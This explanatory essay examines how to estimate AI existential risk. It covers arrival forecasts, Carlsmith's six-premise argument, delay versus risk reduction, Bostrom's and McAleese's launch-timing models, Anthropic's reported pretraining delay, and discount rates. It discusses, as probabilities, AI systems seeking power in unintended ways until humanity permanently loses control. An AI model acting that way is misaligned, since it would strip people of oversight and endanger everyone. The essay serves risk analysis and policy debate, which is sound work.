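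We can infer little about the risk by 2100 from the risk by 2060. The ten-year lag and the steady 0.5% a year give almost the same figure for 2060, but by 2100 the risk has levelled off at 8% under the lag and reached nearly 20% under the steady rate. A forecaster who publishes only "6% by 2060" could be assuming either.

Dividing a fixed-date risk estimate by the chance that transformative AI arrives by that date gives an estimate conditional on its arrival. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and an 81% chance of transformative AI by then. Both estimates exclude worlds where some other catastrophe comes first. Dividing 25% by 81% gives a 31% chance of takeover by 2100 if transformative AI arrives by then, provided that a takeover requires transformative AI.

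But this 31% is the chance of a takeover *before 2100*, given that transformative AI arrives before 2100. If a system arrives in 2095, only the harm it does in the next five years counts. In the invented example with a ten-year lag, the risk by 2060 is 6% and the chance of arrival is 80%. Dividing the first by the second gives 7.5%, although the system's true chance of causing a catastrophe is 10%. Dividing underestimates the eventual risk whenever some of the harm comes after the end date.

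### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made one of the most detailed estimates of this kind. It concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could do with more power. Carlsmith broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In a later project, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for their own figures, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

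| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | 25% |
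| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total is about 5%, plus perhaps a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. The total is low partly because it includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070. If we assume that the systems can be built by then, the first premise drops out and the rest multiply to about 8%. If we also assume strong incentives to build them, which is closer to assuming that people do build them, the result is about 10%. Carlsmith notes that choosing a later date, or assuming that advanced systems are developed, would raise his estimates.

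After the progress since 2021, a reader might raise the probability of the first premise from 65% to 95% and leave the others unchanged, which gives an overall estimate of 7.5%. But the other premises also depend on when the systems arrive. If they arrive in 2030 instead of 2065, they have forty years to do damage before 2070 instead of five. Researchers also have much less time to learn how to make them safe, and Carlsmith was partly counting on that time, writing that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Both changes raise the estimate further.

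In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Earlier arrival alone can hardly explain this, because the product would rise only to 8% even if the first premise were certain. Unless the extra routes account for the rest of the increase, Carlsmith must also have become more worried about at least one of the later premises.

These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". Splitting an argument into many steps may also lower the result, because people are reluctant to give any one step a very high probability. Carlsmith tested this with a three-premise version and again got about 5%, but was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

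Multiplying medians can mislead just as adding them can. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the overall risk was 1%, five times as high. This can happen when forecasters disagree about which premises are likely. For example, if three people judge two premises, one might give 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's individual products are 9%, 9% and 1%, which have a median of 9%.

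Good Judgment also asked about AGI. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that it would arrive by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Dividing their 1% estimate for 2070 by their 80% for Carlsmith's systems gives 1.25%, and dividing it by their 40% for AGI gives 2.5%, both well below 6%. The remaining difference could be harm they expect between 2070 and 2200, or an effect of the different wording.

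### Wave 8's forecast of AGI

The arrival formula needs probabilities for many dates, but surveys often publish only a median year, sometimes with a condition attached. In Wave 8 of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, in which year it would arrive. The median expert gave 80%, with 2050 as the middle year. The date is easy to misread as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but it assumes that AGI comes this century. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption:

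| Date | If AGI arrives before 2100 | With nothing assumed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Without any assumptions, the chance passes 50% halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median year is about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle year of 2047.

The expert figures imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 1.6% until 2039, 2.7% from then until 2065, and 2% for the rest of the century. Clancy used a constant 1.6%, roughly in the middle of the range implied by an Open Philanthropy panel, whose members put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. That constant rate gives a 27.5% chance by 2043, almost exactly what the Wave 8 figures give, but only 71% by 2100, compared with the experts' 80%.

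Suppose an analyst thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrives. Based on Wave 8, the risk by 2050 is 4%, while misreading the median would give 5%. If the catastrophe comes ten years after AGI, only arrivals by 2040 count, and the risk by 2050 is about 2%.

The 2057 figure is approximate because it combines two medians instead of starting from each expert's own answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when more than half of the panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks it will take another five years for most of the panel to agree, should answer 2050.

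The expected share of a panel that will give an answer is easy to confuse with a probability. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute asked the same panel in an earlier question what percentage of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid, but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is sure that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 60% to that question, but nearly 100% if asked for the probability that a majority will choose it. The institute has since corrected its wording.

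The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. An AI could be dangerous long before it meets that standard. For a catastrophe that requires only exceptional skill at hacking or biology, the arrival date to put into the formula may be many years earlier than the panel's.

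## Telling a delay from a reduction in risk

Companies and governments can postpone a dangerous system, which lowers the risk of harm before a given date even if the system is just as dangerous when it arrives. Someone who looks only at "risk by 2040" can't tell whether the danger has shrunk or has only been postponed past 2040.

Suppose a dangerous AI system is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2028 to 2047, and has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe as soon as it arrives. Thirteen of those twenty years fall in or before 2040, so the chance of arrival by then is 65% and the risk of catastrophe is 6.5%. A five-year delay moves the range to 2033–2052. Only eight of those years fall in or before 2040, so the chance of arrival by then drops to 40% and the risk to 4%, but the eventual risk is still 10%.

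| | Danger on arrival | Risk through 2040 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Five-year delay, nothing else changes | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Five-year delay, researchers make the system safer | 8% | 3.2% | 8% |
| Five-year delay, a more careless developer takes the lead | 15% | 6% | 15% |

When researchers use the five years well, the risk through 2040 falls by half, but about three quarters of that fall is postponement that would have happened without any safety work. The last row is more worrying because the eventual risk is 50% higher than with no delay, even though the risk through 2040 is slightly lower.

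If a safe AI would have ended other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, a five-year delay means five more years of exposure to them. Suppose these dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. Humanity then has a 99.5% chance of getting through the extra years and a 92% chance of surviving the safer system. Its overall chance is 91.5%, compared with 90% without the delay. If the other dangers carry a 1% risk each year, the overall chance is only 87.5%, so the delay makes things worse. The break-even point is about 0.44% a year.

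Binder (2021) studied the same trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The general rule is to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by a larger fraction than that year's other dangers reduce it. The rule is hard to dispute, but people disagree widely about both fractions.

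### McAleese's one percentage point a year

McAleese, whose paper treats AI as a step risk, asked in 2022 whether an early or a late superintelligence would be better for humanity's survival. The model starts with the chance that a superintelligence built that year would cause an existential catastrophe. McAleese thought this might be 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on AI alignment. Ord put the risk for the century at 10%, but he was already assuming a lot of future safety work. McAleese chose 50%, between the two, and guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point.

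McAleese then used Ord's figures to estimate how much risk waiting adds. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics together add about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese writes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without building up much risk. In this model, however, research would have nothing left to fix after fifty years.

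New technologies other than AI matter much more. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8% this century, close to his estimate for AI. A safe superintelligence could help people handle these technologies, which is a reason to want it before they arrive. McAleese concludes that delay lowers total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks, and raises it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. A delay of a few years would probably help, but one of several centuries probably wouldn't.

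Spread evenly over the century, 8% is a little under 0.09% a year, so one percentage point of safety progress is still worth about eleven times as much. McAleese says the estimate of safety progress only needs to be right to within a factor of ten, but an error that large would eliminate almost all of that margin.

The estimate of one point a year has little evidence to support it. McAleese also describes it as a guess that the alignment problem would take fifty years to solve, but this restates the estimate and can't serve as a check on it. The constant rate is also a guess. Progress might slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field. The model also treats a year of research in 2022 as worth the same as one in 2040, when researchers might have much more relevant systems to study.

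Delay may also make AI more dangerous in ways that the yearly figures leave out. McAleese discusses a *hardware overhang*, in which computers keep getting cheaper while nobody builds the most powerful AI. When the delay ends, many more groups can afford to build it, including some too small to have a safety team.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts ordinary deaths, which McAleese leaves out. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count, so the loss of future generations doesn't make extinction any worse. Bostrom's 2014 book had already noted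 that this perspective favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary.

Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

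(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Let *p* be the risk if people launch today, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that gives the longest average life is:

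t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is very high, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Even after waiting 9.4 years, someone who starts with a 50% risk still launches with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

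McAleese's numbers lead to the opposite advice in Bostrom's model. With a 50% risk that falls by one point a year, waiting a year raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. But in Bostrom's model 2.5% of the people now alive die during that year, so the best choice is to launch immediately. That yearly loss is about 800 times the 0.003% that McAleese started with, so the two models can lead to different timing even with the same estimate of AI risk.

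However, 2.5% is too high for a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, which is why they have an average of only 40 years left. Bostrom's model spreads their deaths evenly, so it overstates how many will occur in the next few years. With a rate of 0.75%, waiting at least one year would be the better choice in the McAleese example.

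Bostrom's later models also let the usefulness of safety work vary over time. Safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the system itself instead of weaker predecessors and can use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and a slowdown after that. The best pause therefore usually comes after AGI is ready but before its full release, and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some versions, it is worth reaching AGI sooner to get to this period of faster progress, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the best plan is to launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

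The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see a late launch, while a healthy young person has time to wait for a safer one. Discounting later years of life usually lengthens the best wait, though it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom many people now alive care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom includes a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, which favors somewhat more caution. But he does not discuss consent, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population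 should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

Bostrom accepts that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is incomplete. According to a note above the forum version, he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for later work that "might never get done". A commenter on the forum says the calculation has almost no relevance to policy, but predicts that people will use the paper to support a vague case for acceleration. Bostrom replies that the person-affecting perspective could be one part of a more complex moral view, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies.

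That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but including the missing part could easily reverse the answer. If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss than the lives of 8 billion people, and ordinary deaths no longer make up most of the harm from waiting. The calculation is then much more like McAleese's.

### What a delay is worth if the danger stays the same

A five-year delay that leaves the eventual risk at 10% still affects how long people live. If the catastrophe is going to happen, the delay gives about 8.3 billion people up to five more years each. Multiplied by the 10% chance of catastrophe, that is about 4 billion years of life. If the system turns out to be safe and could have stopped people dying, about 310 million people die during the delay who could have been saved, or 280 million after multiplying by the 90% chance of success. The gain and the loss are equal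 if each of those people would have lived about 15 years longer. A pure delay is therefore good for people now alive if AI brings modest medical progress, and very bad for them if it brings anything like Bostrom's 1,400 years.

Most supporters of delay hope to use the time to make AI safer. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with it. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or significantly deceive people, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models are far more informative, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.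 If Amodei is right, a year of delay was worth much less in 2022 than it is now, contrary to McAleese's straight line.

### Anthropic's six weeks

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's November 30, 2026 announcement that Anthropic had delayed a training run. The company moved the *pretraining* of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no safety or security incident led to the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

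The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The median estimate is that dangerous capabilities will arrive 2 to 3 days later, which Lifland says is probably slightly too low. This delay is much shorter than the six-week wait largely because Anthropic postponed only the training run, and its researchers can keep developing better methods with the models they already have.

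In the invented example at the start of this section, delaying the arrival of dangerous AI by three days would lower the risk through 2040 by about 0.004 percentage points. If the six weeks of work on alignment and security cut the danger on arrival from 10% to 9.9%, the risk through 2040 would fall by 0.065 points, about 16 times as much, and the eventual risk would fall by 0.1 points. The AI Futures estimate covers only the postponement, while Anthropic's stated aim was to make the model safer and harder to steal. Someone could still call the delay unimportant because they expect the six weeks to achieve little of that, but its length of 2 to 3 days isn't a good enough reason.

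Repeated waits have a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly better model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, if they continued for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

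Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They got 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They explain that research loses little time because it continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other, and both fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

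### Delaying one company or the whole field

The world's risk depends on when the first company builds a dangerous system, and a delay at one company may not change that date. Suppose company A would build one in March and company B in June. If A waits six weeks, the world gains six weeks. If A waits six months, B builds one first, the world gains only three months, and people's safety then depends on how careful B is. If A was never going to be first, its delay may gain the world no time.

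A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter argues that if a company believes things will go well 80% of the time if it builds the system and 60% if a rival does, then stopping would double the risk from 20% to 40%. This argument is weak because every company can believe the same about itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's presence in the race speeds up its rivals, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a delay at a leading company could also slow its rivals slightly, which a calculation that holds their dates fixed would miss.

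Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. Nobody has to enforce it, and it ends when a rival catches up. But Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, but does want governments to coordinate the pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such coordination. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

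A delay of the whole field can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that a government ban might exempt military work, or drive research into secret projects and less cooperative countries. A pause that comes too early could convince people that pausing is useless just before they need to do it again. Some critics fear that development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that current progress depends on huge investment, which would be hard to revive once investors had lost confidence. A permanent halt would keep the yearly risk from superintelligence very low, but it would be a disaster to someone who thinks that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

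An announced delay might also postpone nothing. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic has finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't judge the size of a delay without knowing what the company would otherwise have done.

### Reporting two figures

An estimate of a delay's effect should include both the risk by a near date and the eventual risk, each with and without the delay. If the delay lowers only the near-term risk, it has postponed the danger, but if it lowers both, it has also made AI safer. It also helps to state how dangerous AI would be when it arrives, which shows how much safety progress the estimate assumes, and whether the delay applies to one company or to everyone.

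If the eventual risk is too hard to estimate, analysts can use the risk by a late enough date instead. Under the median expert's AGI forecast in Wave 8, and assuming a 10% chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives, a five-year delay lowers the risk by 2050 from 4% to about 3.1%, a fall of nearly a quarter. The risk by 2100 falls only from 8% to about 7.7%, because the delay moves few of the possible arrival dates past the end of the century. A policy that lowers the 2100 figure by much more than that must do more than postpone AGI by five years.

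For a delay of decades, both figures should cover existential catastrophe from every cause. If they covered only AI, a pandemic that wiped out humanity during the delay would count in the AI policy's favor, because it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

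## Weighing harms that fall after the horizon

Two people can agree on the risk by 2040 and on the eventual risk but still want different policies, because they disagree about how much harm after 2040 matters. Using a cut-off date gives no weight to any harm after it.

Economists usually reduce the weight gradually instead. A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less than present ones. At a rate *r*, a loss *t* years from now counts for this fraction of the same loss today:

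1 / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 1%, a loss in 2100, 74 years from now, counts for 48% of the same loss today. At 3.5% it counts for 7.8%, and at 5% it counts for 2.7%.

| Year of the loss | Cut-off after 2050 | 1% a year | 3.5% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100% | 96% | 87% | 82% |
| 2050 | 100% | 79% | 44% | 31% |
| 2100 | 0 | 48% | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| 2226 | 0 | 14% | 0.1% | 0.006% |

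A cut-off at 2050 gives full weight to harms before that year, which is more than any of the three discount rates gives them. For harms in the 23rd century, a 5% rate has almost the same effect as the cut-off, because it reduces their weight nearly to zero.

### Reasons to discount

Most governments that set a discount rate by thinking about welfare start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

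r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is *pure time preference*, the extra weight people give to a benefit just because it comes sooner.

The other term, μg, is there because later people will probably be richer. Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ, the *elasticity of marginal utility*, measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If μ is 1, a person who becomes 1% richer gets about 1% less benefit from an extra pound. With growth of 2% a year, people in 2100 would be 4.3 times as rich as we are, so an extra pound would do them less than a quarter as much good.

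If people in the future are richer than us, that is a reason to discount their financial losses, but not their deaths. Dying in 2100 is no smaller a loss for someone who is richer. The distinction matters a lot for AI because some economists think AI could raise growth to 10% a year. When μ is 1, the wealth term alone would then be 10%, so a financial loss several decades away would count for almost nothing, while a death would count for as much as before. The argument for discounting money reverses if a catastrophe makes people poorer, since an extra pound would then be worth more to them than to us.

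### Whether later lives should count for less

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 against giving later lives less weight just because they come later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, which hardly anyone would defend. Parfit and Cowen accept that later effects are often less certain, that later people may be richer, and that money invested now can grow. But they think analysts should account for each of these directly, because none of them depends on the date itself. If a prediction of a death in 2100 is only half as likely to come true, we should halve the probability but still treat the death as just as bad.

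One argument for discounting later harms is that a democratic government should follow its citizens, who prefer benefits sooner, but the people who would bear those harms have no vote. A stronger objection to a zero discount rate is that it could require enormous sacrifices from people alive now, because so many people may live later. Parfit and Cowen answer that there may be a limit to the sacrifices morality can demand of anyone, which is different from saying that later people matter less.

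The best-known dispute over the numbers was about climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% for δ, 1 for μ and about 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, also an economist, used 1.5% for δ and 2 for μ, which gives 5.5% if consumption grows by 2% a year. A loss in 2100 counts for 36% of a present loss at Stern's rate and 1.9% at Nordhaus's, so their advice on how fast to cut emissions was bound to differ.

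Nordhaus wanted a discount rate that matches the returns people earn on investments. If other investments earn 5.5%, a project that earns 1.4% leaves later people poorer than they could have been. Stern thought market returns show how people plan their own lives, not what they owe their descendants. For AI, Nordhaus's argument is weaker if the harm is extinction, because nobody would be alive later to benefit from the higher returns.

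### Official rates in Britain and the United States

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), part of the British government's guidance on judging public projects, adds a term *L* to the Ramsey formula for catastrophes and other risks that ordinary appraisals leave out. The version published in February reaches 3.5%:

0.5% impatience + 1% catastrophic risk + 1 × 2% growth = 3.5%

The discount rate falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75 because nobody knows what the right rate will be. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a loss in 2100 counts for either 48% or 2.7% of a present loss. The average is 25%, which is equivalent to a steady rate of 1.9%. Over ten years, the same calculation gives a rate of 2.8%. The equivalent rate is lower over longer periods because the average depends more on the lower of the two possible rates.

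For effects on life and health, the guidance drops the wealth term and starts the discount rate at 1.5%. Under the full schedules, a financial loss in 2100 counts for about 10% as much as one today, and a death for 36%. For projects that last more than 50 years, analysts must also repeat the calculation without pure time preference, a rule that HM Treasury bases on Stern's review. Since 2018, HM Treasury has ended these calculations after 125 years, so British appraisals combine a discount rate with a cut-off.

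On September 4, 2026, the Treasury announced that it would cut the main rate to 3% (Parashuraman, Reuters). The announcement follows an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026). Freeman and Groom lower the growth assumption to 1.5%, raise μ to 1.25, and subtract half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable, which gives 1.875%. They settle on 2% after comparing this figure with bond yields and other evidence, then add one percentage point because most public projects pay off best when people are already doing well.

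Freeman and Groom recommend a much lower discount rate, 1.5%, for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that bring benefits mainly in disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. Under their schedules, a benefit in 2100 from such a project would count for 41% as much as the same benefit today, compared with 14% for an ordinary project. Work to prevent an AI disaster seems to fit the description, but departments would have to persuade the Treasury to allow the exception. Freeman and Groom would also replace the separate discount rate for health with a monetary value of health that rises over time.

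American agencies have used higher discount rates. According to a 2008 account cited in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to use both 3% and 7%, and the Environmental Protection Agency used 2% and 3%. The White House changed its guidance to 2% in 2023, but in 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the earlier version, with 3% and 7%. At a 3% rate, a loss in 2100 counts for 11% as much as the same loss today, and at 7% it counts for less than 1% as much.

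### Extinction as a reason to discount

Stern's 0.1% annual rate allowed for the chance that humanity will die out, leaving nobody to enjoy a policy's benefits, and not for impatience. It implies a 9.5% chance of extinction in a century. If the Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk stood only for extinction, it would imply 63%. But Freeman and Groom point out that the Treasury's guidance never specified how the 1% was divided among extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete. They keep the figure but justify it as a premium for economic risk.

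A high estimate of AI risk is therefore a reason to give less weight to distant benefits, but how much less depends on when the danger ends. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year. If that rate continued until 2100, there would be a 46% chance that anyone was alive to use a flood barrier that year, so its benefits in that year would count for 46% of their full value. If the danger ends after ten years, those benefits should be reduced once, by 10%, rather than discounted every year.

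This adjustment is for benefits that depend on people surviving. Applying it to the AI catastrophe itself would usually count the same risk twice. A forecast of a 5% chance of extinction between 2050 and 2100 already allows for the possibility that humanity won't survive until 2050.

Even very pessimistic estimates of extinction risk can't justify the official discount rates on their own. A 20% risk of extinction per century is equivalent to a discount rate of only 0.22% a year. The risk would have to be 97% per century to justify a 3.5% rate by itself.

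### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examines how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and society chooses how many years to use it. The discount rate does not affect this choice, because it changes the value of the gains and of the lives lost by the same proportion.

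The elasticity μ strongly affects how long society should use AI. Suppose the extinction risk is 1% a year. If μ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. If μ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% total risk. If the risk is instead 2% a year, society should never start, for either value of μ. Jones made up both annual risks for illustration.

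In Jones's richer model, adopting AI means taking a single risk of extinction at the start, so the model doesn't need a yearly risk. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Elasticity μ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
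|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When μ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. This is why Bostrom's paper on timing, which assumes dramatic medical progress, so often recommends an early launch.

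In this model, lowering the discount rate can favour either caution or haste. When μ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, for example, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates, because there is more to lose. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%.

The model takes the discount rate, subtracts the birth rate and adds the death rate, which gives 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Dividing 1 by each figure gives the weight of the whole future, about 182 years' worth of present welfare without AI and 2,000 with it. A gamble on AI that fails nine times in ten therefore still averages 200 years' worth, more than the 182 without AI.

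That result depends largely on the assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The highest acceptable risk is then 50%, which is still high. Both calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people think the first is worse, and that their view would justify more caution.

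The choice between AI now and no AI at all is also too narrow. Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for economic growth that doesn't depend on deploying AI. Houlden finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that people will build AI. It also assumes a 1% chance that everyone dies at the end of a ten-year period, during which people can pay to reduce the risk. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The analysis gives no weight to people who will be born later.

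American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Once the limits on how far spending can reduce the risk are included, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

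| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

The inputs are mostly guesses, so Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. With the original values for everything else, recommended spending is zero once the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, so recommended spending would be zero on their estimate.

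The best yearly amount also depends on when the danger comes. If the danger comes after five years instead of ten, the amount rises slightly, to 16.9%, and if the danger comes after twenty, the amount falls to 10.2%. The total still grows with the period, from less than one year's GDP over five years to about two years' GDP over twenty.

Jones discounts by about 1% a year. Putting higher rates into the same formula, while keeping the $10 million value of a life, gives these results:

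| Years until the danger | 1% (Jones) | 3.5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
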